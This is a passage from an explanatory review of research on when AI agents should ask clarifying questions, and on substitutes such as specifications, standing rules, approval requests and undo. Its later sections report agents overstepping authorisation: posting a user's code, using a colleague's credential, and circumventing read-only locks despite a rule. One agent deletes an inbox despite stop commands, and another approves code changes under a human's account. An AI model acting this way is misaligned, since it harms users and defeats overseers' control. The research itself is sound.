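|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mailing goes out for good | 4 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
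| The same, but only half of questions get a useful answer | 4 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| The manager can have a draft redone | 9.6 | 10 | 0.4 | No |

The agent is equally unsure in all three rows, so doubt alone can't determine whether to ask. Let p be the probability of the likelier reading. When the mistake is permanent, asking is worth 30(1 − p). Asking has a downside of 1, so the agent should ask unless it is about 97% sure. When the manager can have the work redone, asking is worth 2(1 − p). That never exceeds the downside, even if the two readings are equally likely, so the agent should always go ahead.

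A cautious third option can also make a question less valuable. If the agent could prepare both mailings and send neither, and this were worth 7 to the manager in either case, the best result without asking would rise from 4 to 7 and the value of asking would fall from 6 to 3.

### How systems estimate it

A real agent has to estimate these numbers. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model do the whole calculation. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the likely answers, revises its probabilities for each answer, and works out how much better its choice would then be.

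The researchers tested this method on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, and choosing flights and products. A right answer was worth 1 for the animal and 10 for the illness. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence fell below a set level, sometimes did as well, but only after the researchers had tuned that level for each task and each penalty for asking, because confidence doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake.

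*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user corrects a wrong result. Its system, REVOIR, predicts what would happen if it asked and what would happen if it acted and the user objected, and picks the better course. The paper compares two versions of a test on ambiguous factual questions, one in which the first answer was final and one in which a simulated user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method needed more clarification in total. This is an example of the third row of the table, and it gives some support to the idea that corrections can replace questions. But a wrong answer in a chat does no harm before the user corrects it, unlike a wrong mailing.

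REVOIR also did well in a simulated kitchen, where an agent had to cook for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples from other users, it satisfied about as many preferences as an agent that always asked, with about one eleventh as many questions.

A tool's definition shows what information an agent still needs before using the tool. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use this to separate uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about what to write next. If a user says "call Alex from work" and the address book has two people called Alex, a model that considers only the words may ask which one. If only one of them has a work number, the agent doesn't need to ask.

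Their method treats each remaining value of a setting as equally likely. If Maya has two phone numbers, each has a probability of 0.5. An answer would raise the best option's probability to 1, so the question is worth 0.5. Each further question about the same setting carries a penalty (0.5 in the main experiments), so asking about Maya's number a second time would gain nothing.

Suri and colleagues tested the method on requests for tasks such as editing documents, controlling a car and booking travel. On ambiguous requests, an agent based on GPT-4o using the method got 59.7% of its tool calls right and asked 1.4 questions per task. The best competing agent got 55.7% right with 2.6 questions, and a plain agent with a question tool got 42.9% right with 2.7. The agent using the method still asked about one question per task when the request was already complete, perhaps because the first question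 about any setting carries no penalty.

This method avoids relying on the model's stated confidence, but it leaves out two things that mattered in the mailing example. It treats all remaining options as equally likely, although the manager probably meant the retail customers. It also treats every wrong tool call as equally bad, so a question about a deletion gets the same value as a question about a font if both have two possible answers.

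### Training models to ask better questions

Instead of calculating the value of each question while it works, a model can learn from practice which questions help. Deng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent. The reward, for making the user's goal easier to predict, was

R = (1/L) [ log P(G | x, q, y) − log P(G | x) ]

Here G is the user's true goal, L is its length in tokens (roughly, pieces of words), and x is the conversation so far. Asking nothing scores zero, and a question that only adds distracting text can score below zero, so the model learns when not to ask.

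In tests with five different agents on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, the average success rate was 23.6% without questions and 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was 23.0%, slightly lower than without questions.

However, the most informative question isn't always the most valuable one. If the manager is equally likely to want the list sorted by surname or by town, the answer carries one bit of information. The answer about retail or trade customers carries only 0.72 bits, because one option is already more likely. An agent that maximises information would therefore ask about sorting first, even though the other question protects the firm from a mistake it can't undo. To compare the two aims, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that maximised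 information instead of value. With GPT-5.4-mini, it asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the original for similar accuracy.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing facts make software repairs fail, to find a better reward. They removed different kinds of information from bug reports and ran an agent on 700 of the shortened versions. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7%. They then used a statistical method to divide credit among the kinds of information. Details of the error received the most credit (0.183), followed by guidance on how to write the fix (0.098) and the behaviour the user expected (0.057). This order is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

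The researchers conclude that the facts people most often omit are not the ones that matter most, but their paper is inconsistent about which fact is omitted most often. In the text, it is expected behaviour, missing from 65% of reports, while a table gives that figure for details of the error. If the table is right, the most common gap is also the most harmful one.

The study also counted a question as answerable by the user if the full report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as an error message, while unanswerable ones often asked about the program's inner workings.

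A model with 8 billion parameters was then trained to ask important questions that users could answer, without repeating the report or using stock questions. With its questions, the coding agent solved 36.8% of 250 problems, compared with 22.4% without questions and 41.6% with the full report. With GPT-5's questions, the agent solved 35.6%, only three fewer problems, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per problem and the trained model asked 3.0.

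When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. This is a much larger loss than in the constructed example, where a question with a 50% chance of a useful answer was still worth 3. In that example, a useless answer did no harm beyond that of asking the question, whereas Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions filled the agent's context with text that made its work worse. Even with the full training, only 37% of the model's questions were answerable.

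### Questions whose answers change the program

In programming, an agent can check whether a question matters by writing the program for each interpretation. *CONTRA* uses the benchmark *ClarifyCodeBench*, and overlapping teams at Peking University produced both. To build the benchmark, the team deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming exercises. One example asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. For each deleted detail, two annotators wrote the question that would recover it.

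*CONTRA* has a model list as many questions as it can, each with two plausible answers. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. *CONTRA* keeps a question if, for some input, at least two programs in each group agree on a result and the two groups' results differ. It requires agreement within each group because a bug in one program could also make the results differ.

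The agents could ask up to five questions per exercise, and the test included 80 complete exercises that needed none. The score, F1, combines the share of the annotators' questions that an agent asked with the share of its own questions that matched one of them. Averaged over four models, *CONTRA* scored 41.2%. The best rival, Edwards and Schuster's method of having a second agent watch for gaps, scored 27.3%. *ClarifyCodeBench* also has a measure that gives a useful question full credit in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. *CONTRA* scored 38.3% on this measure and the best rival 26.0%.

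Most of the annotators' questions appeared on the initial lists within about four rounds. About half passed the checks, and the agents asked 38% of them. So the models could generate most of the right questions but discarded many of them while trying to avoid bad ones.

With a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, *CONTRA* asked 21% of the annotators' questions, compared with 6% for Claude Code and 8% for OpenHands, another coding agent. *CONTRA* and Claude Code each asked something needless on 5% of the complete exercises, while OpenHands did so on 32.5%.

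Better questions hardly improved the finished programs. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% passed their tests, compared with 64.0% for the best competing method. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% passed, compared with 56.1%. Perhaps the agents often guessed the missing detail correctly, or failed for other reasons. A question can also pass the check because of one unusual input that the tests don't include. The check is similar to the one in Ask2Decide, which determines whether a fact would change the best plan, but it doesn't measure how much the difference matters or how likely each answer is.

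The same check can help when nobody is there to answer. The researchers built a Claude Code plugin that reviews the finished work and lists decisions the request left open. In 40 small tasks, 116 of the 262 decisions it reported were missing from the agent's own account. From such a list, the manager could learn on Friday morning that the agent had chosen the retail customers. In one demonstration, the coding cost $0.47 and the review another $0.23.

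### Where the estimates fail

An overconfident agent will calculate that it doesn't need to ask. In the mailing example, suppose it puts the chance of "retail" at 98% when the true figure is 80%. It will value the question at 0.6, less than the cost of asking, and send the mailing. The true expected result is 4, compared with 9 if it had asked, after subtracting that cost.

Agents can also ask too much if they overestimate the value of their questions. Dong and colleagues tested increasing penalties for each question in their guessing games. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, their method scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. At 0.20, their method scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method shouldn't do worse on average than asking nothing, so the model was probably overestimating the value of its questions. The researchers also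 found that the model's probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for illnesses, where mistakes would matter more outside a game.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help models decide when to ask a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, working without their method, asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. They suggest that the model spent the extra effort improving its answer rather than checking whether it had understood the request. *ClarifyCodeBench* reports a similar result for programming, where reasoning improved the code but barely helped models detect ambiguity.

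A harder problem is that the agent can only weigh the interpretations it has listed. If it weighs retail against trade customers but never considers that both lists include people who have unsubscribed, it won't assign any value to asking about them, even if its probabilities for retail and trade are accurate.

Comparing several models might reveal some of these gaps. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) give the same request to different models in *CLAIM* and treat disagreement among their answers as a sign that the request needs clarifying. But they acknowledge that models can also agree when essential information is missing. If every model would delete the unsubscribed customers, the comparison would not prompt a question to the manager. *CLAIM* therefore has another model check whether the request itself is complete, although that model may miss the same gap.

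### What too many questions cost

Some questions take more of the user's attention than others. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) give every question one point, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if the agent could have done without it. To check this scoring against human judgement, two annotators compared pairs of conversations. Among pairs with the same number of questions where the annotators saw a difference, they found the conversation with more points more tiring 75% of the time. Unnecessary questions accounted for most of this, and the length of the questions made little difference.

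The researchers then limited how many questions eight models could ask simulated users in customer-service and shopping tasks. Without a limit, the models asked 2.8 questions per task and averaged 49.4 points out of 100.

| Limit per task | Attention saved | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
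| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Limited questioning therefore keeps much of the benefit of asking, though less than the small loss of points suggests, because the models scored many of their points without asking anything. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a limit is worthwhile for users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of demand on their attention.

Asking the models to be sparing with questions reduced the attention used by only 16%. An adapted version of Dong and colleagues' rule, which asks a question only if the agent estimates that the information is worth asking for, used slightly more attention than having no rule. This is the strongest evidence here against relying on an agent's own estimates, though a different version of the rule might do better.

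The models varied a lot in how much they gained from asking questions. In telecom support, GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points from 1.6 questions per task, while GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from 5.7 questions. When three points were deducted for each unit of attention, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one.

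Agents that ask too many questions can still miss the important ones. In the shopping tasks, each simulated customer had about seven unstated requirements, and even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of them, so a limit can't fix this. Checking each question against a record of what the user had already said helped somewhat, reducing the demand on users' attention by another 13% at the same limits. But in the shopping tasks, the check also blocked some useful questions because the agent mistook options on a product page for the customer's choices.

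All these limits apply to one agent doing one task. If a manager has ten agents and each may ask three questions, up to thirty questions could arrive in a morning. Each agent might correctly estimate the benefit of its question at 1.5 and the harm of a single interruption at 1. But if the tenth interruption of the morning does harm of 2, the manager would be better off without it, and no agent can tell that from its own task. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and call this a simplification. Timing matters too, and Gulati and colleagues cite studies of office work in which the effect of an interruption depended on when it came.

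A shared queue might help by ranking the questions from all the agents and passing on only the most valuable. The question about who gets Friday's mailing could then reach the manager before nine others about date formats. But the agents would have to score their questions on the same scale, and an overconfident agent would put its most important question near the bottom.

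## What written instructions, approvals and undo can do in place of conversation

Ranking an agent's questions doesn't help on Thursday night, when the manager is asleep and can't answer them. Beforehand, the manager can write a fuller instruction, set rules that apply to every job, or have the software hold certain actions until someone approves them. The manager can also keep a backup and check the list on Friday. Each of these works only if somebody notices the problem in time, and the deadline is different for each.

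### Detailed specifications

Before the work starts, a specification describes the result someone wants. If the manager writes "merge the duplicates, keep everyone who has unsubscribed, and make a backup first", the agent doesn't need to ask about any of the three. In the experiments, complete written requests worked better than questions, but the researchers who prepared those requests already knew what mattered.

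Software developers now often try to do this themselves, and call it spec-driven development. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, read Reddit discussions and examined 266 active public projects. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably, but that planning and review took more effort. They used specifications selectively and mainly for new features, where the experiments on coding agents found that a lack of conversation hurt results most.

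These are the impressions of people who chose the method, and eight of the 21 had built tools for it. The researchers suggest that individual developers may benefit because they clarify what they want before they delegate. A manager who has to write a line about each type of customer is more likely to remember those who have unsubscribed. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that a developer can draft a specification in minutes by talking to the agent that will do the work, so some of the conversation happens earlier.

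That benefit shrinks if the agent does most of the thinking. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student software projects, found 27 prompts that asked an agent to write the specification. Their median length was 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". A long document written from those five words consists almost entirely of the agent's guesses. The student can correct them in review, but the document's length doesn't show how much the student contributed.

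Writing specifications first can also improve measured results for reasons that have little to do with anyone's intent. In *SpecFirst* (2026), a specification step before coding raised test pass rates by 6.9 to 21.3% across four models on 200 programming tasks. The agent wrote the specification by probing an existing program, so it recorded behaviour it could observe. This is evidence that investigating before coding helps, but it leaves open whether a specification can bring out what a person hasn't mentioned.

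*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a stricter procedure. The agent first interviews the user, one question per message, and records each decision and the alternatives the user rejected. It then writes a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user must approve each document before the next stage begins. A second agent checks every document against a fixed list of defects. In 15 of the 20 first drafts from the four projects with surviving reviews, it found a defect serious enough to block the work.

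The 15 in 20 figure is rough because the researchers were the only users, they had no comparison group, and the reviewer was a language model. It still suggests that a first draft needs checking even after an interview.

A specification can state limits as well as goals. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues, who ran the GLM-4.6 model in Claude Code on 76 pairs of tasks. When the prompt ended with a block stating what the user had authorised and what was out of scope, the agent never went beyond the request. Without the block, it did so in 17.1% of runs. Qu and colleagues warn that such a test measures whether an agent obeys the text, not whether it can work out the boundary itself. Obedience would be enough for a manager who had thought of the boundary beforehand.

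#### Stating the purpose

Armies prepare for situations nobody foresaw with a statement of commander's intent, which gives subordinates the aim of an operation and the outcome the commander wants, so that they can adapt when the plan fails. The manager's equivalent might be "only people who still want our mail should get it, now and after future imports". An agent could infer that it should keep the unsubscribe records, even though the sentence doesn't mention deleting anything.

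*Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) describes an experiment by Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, on how well written orders convey a commander's intent. Four battalion commanders each wrote orders for four company commanders. Shattuck then presented two changes in the situation and compared what the company commanders would do with what their superiors expected. The superiors judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. The researchers threw out six of those matches, leaving 11 of 32, or 34%.

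In three of those six, the subordinate had chosen a substantially different action, but the superior accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Stewart objects that the experiment scored whether subordinates picked one expected action, when a different action may also have fit the commander's intent. He suspects that this was true of some of the other 15 responses. His objection seems right, and it also applies to agents. For example, the manager would probably accept unsubscribed customers on a separate list or marked on the main one. The 34% is therefore a poor estimate of how often written intent fails, although almost half the responses did not match even by the superiors' own count.

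Trained writers also tend to leave out the most useful parts. According to Stewart, the psychologist Gary Klein analysed 35 intent statements from US Army exercises and found that only eight explained the higher-level goals. More than a third of the content described the plan, which the orders already covered elsewhere. The rarest element was "anti-goals", the outcomes to avoid. Klein thought the higher-level goals might be missing because no higher-level unit took part in the exercises. Still, instructions that list the steps but omit the reasons and the outcomes to avoid give an agent little help when something unexpected happens.

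### Standing rules

A standing rule applies to every job until someone changes it. "Never delete a customer who has unsubscribed" would protect this mailing and all later ones, and the manager could write it after the first mistake. Rules therefore suit gaps that recur, and they let a correction from one conversation carry over to runs where nobody is available to repeat it.

Coding agents read such rules from files in the project, often called AGENTS.md. Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that agents followed the instructions in these files well, but that the files didn't generally raise success on tasks and increased running costs by over 20% on average. Overviews of the project didn't help. Gloaguen concludes that the files are useful for unusual practices. The rule about unsubscribed customers is one of these, because a competent agent can recognize a duplicate without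 instructions but has to be told how this firm's web shop handles imports.

Agents often follow a written rule even after it has gone out of date. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex in which an old instruction file contradicted the current code. Unless someone added a correction, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file. If the firm's rule names the column that records unsubscribes, and the web shop later moves that information elsewhere, an agent may keep using the old column, while a colleague might ask why it was empty.

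#### What people choose when they write the rules

Software can enforce some rules whether or not the agent reads and remembers them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether ordinary users write rules that protect them. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

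One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the group, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group decided beforehand on a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | A model filters the requests | Users write rules |
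|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the software asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The participants who wrote rules got the least protection, mainly because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask" rules, which only postpone the decision. Under those rules, participants had to decide on 199 unrequested actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

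"Never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, but also 11 that the task needed. That may be why people avoided them, since a ban on deleting anything would also stop the agent from removing real duplicates. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, the amount or the purpose. The manager's rule about unsubscribed customers is one example, but writing it requires knowing about the problem.

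The experiment shows fairly clearly that people who have the chance to decide in advance often don't take it. It doesn't establish that writing rules makes people approve more. The third group saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back, and the groups differed in several other ways. The gap between that group and the one with a filtering model was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, and no participant risked real money or mail.

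### Approval requests during the work

An approval request reaches the user just before the agent acts, so the user doesn't have to foresee every problem when writing the instruction. If a manager forgot about unsubscribed customers, a request to delete 50 of them would be a reminder. Somebody still has to decide beforehand which actions need approval.

An approval request also shows only what the agent proposes, in the software's words. If the agent keeps the newer entry of each pair and only the older one has an unsubscribe mark, the merge will lose that mark, but "Merge 340 duplicates?" doesn't show this. A request can't reveal a step the agent left out either, such as making a backup.

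In Yan's experiment, even the people who reviewed every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Thirty of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and someone who accepts a helpful offer has clarified what they want. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the task, participants had judged examples of the same actions. When an "ask" rule later sent them an unrequested action that they had said the assistant should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. They may have changed their minds when they saw the action in context, or they may have approved it without much thought.

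Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's confidence is weak evidence that approvals are working. An approval may also come from an agent rather than a person. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change to its main code. For 71 of the 263 changes made under that requirement, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

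In an unattended run, a permanent deletion can reasonably wait until morning for approval. Holding all 340 merges would be a mistake, because the manager probably wouldn't read that many requests carefully on Friday.

### Limits that agents misread and limits that they cross

Better wording helps only when an agent hasn't understood what someone wants or allows. An agent that knows the limit and crosses it anyway needs different training or software that stops it, because it would learn nothing new from another conversation. The two failures can look the same from outside, and much of the evidence on agents that exceed their instructions doesn't distinguish between them.

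*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user authorised, and built 286 tasks from them. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also posts the user's code on the forum under the user's name. Every task could be completed in an acceptable way, and no access control blocked the unauthorised action.

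Four models, each tested at two reasoning levels and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs. Agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of them, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, reasoning level and harness. Among the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action. But every task was based on a case in which an agent had gone wrong, or on a variation of one, so users shouldn't expect the same rate in ordinary work. The count also leaves out any unauthorised action that the researchers hadn't listed for the task.

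More reasoning made no overall difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). In the search for Sophia Silva's second booking, by contrast, more reasoning led an older model to look before it acted. Perhaps more reasoning helps an agent find a fact but not recognize that a decision belongs to someone else. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

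Agents could consult a simulated user throughout. They overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they did so before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This somewhat supports keeping conversation open. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have both asked more and overstepped less in runs where they were more careful. The simulated user refused unauthorised actions when an agent proposed them but never volunteered the limit, so a question about something else would not have helped.

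#### Adding the missing rule

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) comes closer to separating misunderstanding from disobedience. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from the Stanford collection, cut each one partway through, and had a model continue it by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. They steered each session into three situations with each of three agents, for a total of 900 audits.

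In one situation where the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. The models seem to have misread the questions as requests for changes, because people often use a question such as "Why is this slow?" as a polite request. In one session, Kimi K3 reasoned that the user probably wanted an explanation and "possibly implementation", then edited a file. The counts include harmless edits to comments and documents, so the actual damage was smaller.

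In another case, an agent couldn't push its work because its password or token had failed, but a nearby file contained one belonging to a named colleague. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Some agents never came across it, which may partly explain the low rate.

In the remaining situation, the agent needed to change a file that was set to read-only, and nothing explained why the file was locked. Agents got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, often describing it as something to repair. Lim and Neo then repeated the sessions with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions.

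The two models that stopped had gone wrong only because the sentence was missing, so any channel that supplied it would have worked. Kimi K3 had the same sentence. In one of the 13 sessions, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then reasoned that it needed to "work around it". In another, less deliberate session, it unlocked the file by reflex, reread the rule, and left the contents alone. A clarifying question would not have given it any new information in either session.

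#### Summer Yue's inbox

In a well-known case from February 2026, a clear instruction failed in another way. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, used an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email and told it to wait for confirmation. This arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but the agent deleted her real inbox, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

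Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", in an instruction Willison reproduces. She explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to make room for more, and that her instruction got lost. Screenshots show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands to trash old mail. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

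Yue had already used the same arrangement successfully, so the agent didn't misread the request at the start. If her account is right, it no longer had the original instruction and so didn't knowingly break it. Her later messages are harder to classify, because the model may have read them and continued, or the software may not have passed them on while the commands were running. Yue wasn't certain of the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find beforehand, and wondered whether she had missed one.

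On any of these readings, further clarification would not have saved the mail. A separate program that blocked every deletion until Yue pressed a button would have saved it, because it wouldn't have depended on what the model remembered. Yue also seemed to have a way to correct the model, but an interruption can replace conversation only if it stops the work.

### Checking and undoing the result

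Of these substitutes, only review and undo can deal with a mistake nobody foresaw. The manager can look at Friday's list, see that a familiar customer is missing, and restore the entry if someone has kept a copy.

The manager has to notice, and the agent's report may not help, since agents that could undo a cancellation often failed to mention the other booking. Comparing the data before and after the work is more dependable. Abdo and Brom built such a check into their workflow. The main agent records the name, size and modification time of every file in the project's output folder and compares them again after each group of tasks. It is supposed to stop if it finds a change that no task had declared.

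The check flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 runs but stopped work in only four. Most of the flagged changes came from the authors' own requests during the work or from the surrounding software, so agents made few of them. The authors also found undeclared changes that the main agent had recorded as clean. The same model ran the check, judged the result and decided whether to stop. This weakness is avoidable, since an ordinary program could compare the manager's two lists and show the entries that had disappeared, with their unsubscribe marks.

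Undo also works only until an effect spreads. Yan's experiment included seven unrequested actions. A user might get a refund for the lounge pass or take down a public post, but other people could already have read the post. The user can't undo an agent's reading of a bank statement or the permanent deletion that was also among the seven. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. A manager who is asleep can't use a short countdown, so the delay has to last until someone is available to check.

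For the customer list, this means separating the cleaning from the mailing. The agent can merge and delete entries on Thursday night if a backup exists, and the software can hold the mailing until the manager has seen which entries changed. Restoring the list after the mailing would bring back the unsubscribe records, but people who had unsubscribed would already have received the mailing.

| Substitute | Gaps it can close | When it works | Who must notice the problem | What it leaves open |
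|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed specification | Facts and limits the user knows; a stated purpose may settle some surprises | Before the work | The user, while writing or reviewing it | Whatever the user forgets |
| Standing rules | Needs that recur from job to job | Before every later job | Someone who has met the problem or can predict it | New circumstances, outdated rules, and anything set to "ask" |
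| Approval requests | Unwanted actions that the agent proposes | During the work | Whoever chooses which actions to hold, then the user who reads the request | Missing steps and side effects that the request doesn't show |
| Review and undo | Unforeseen mistakes that show in the result | After the work, before the effects spread | The user, or a program that compares before and after | Sent mail, exposed data and mistakes nobody spots |
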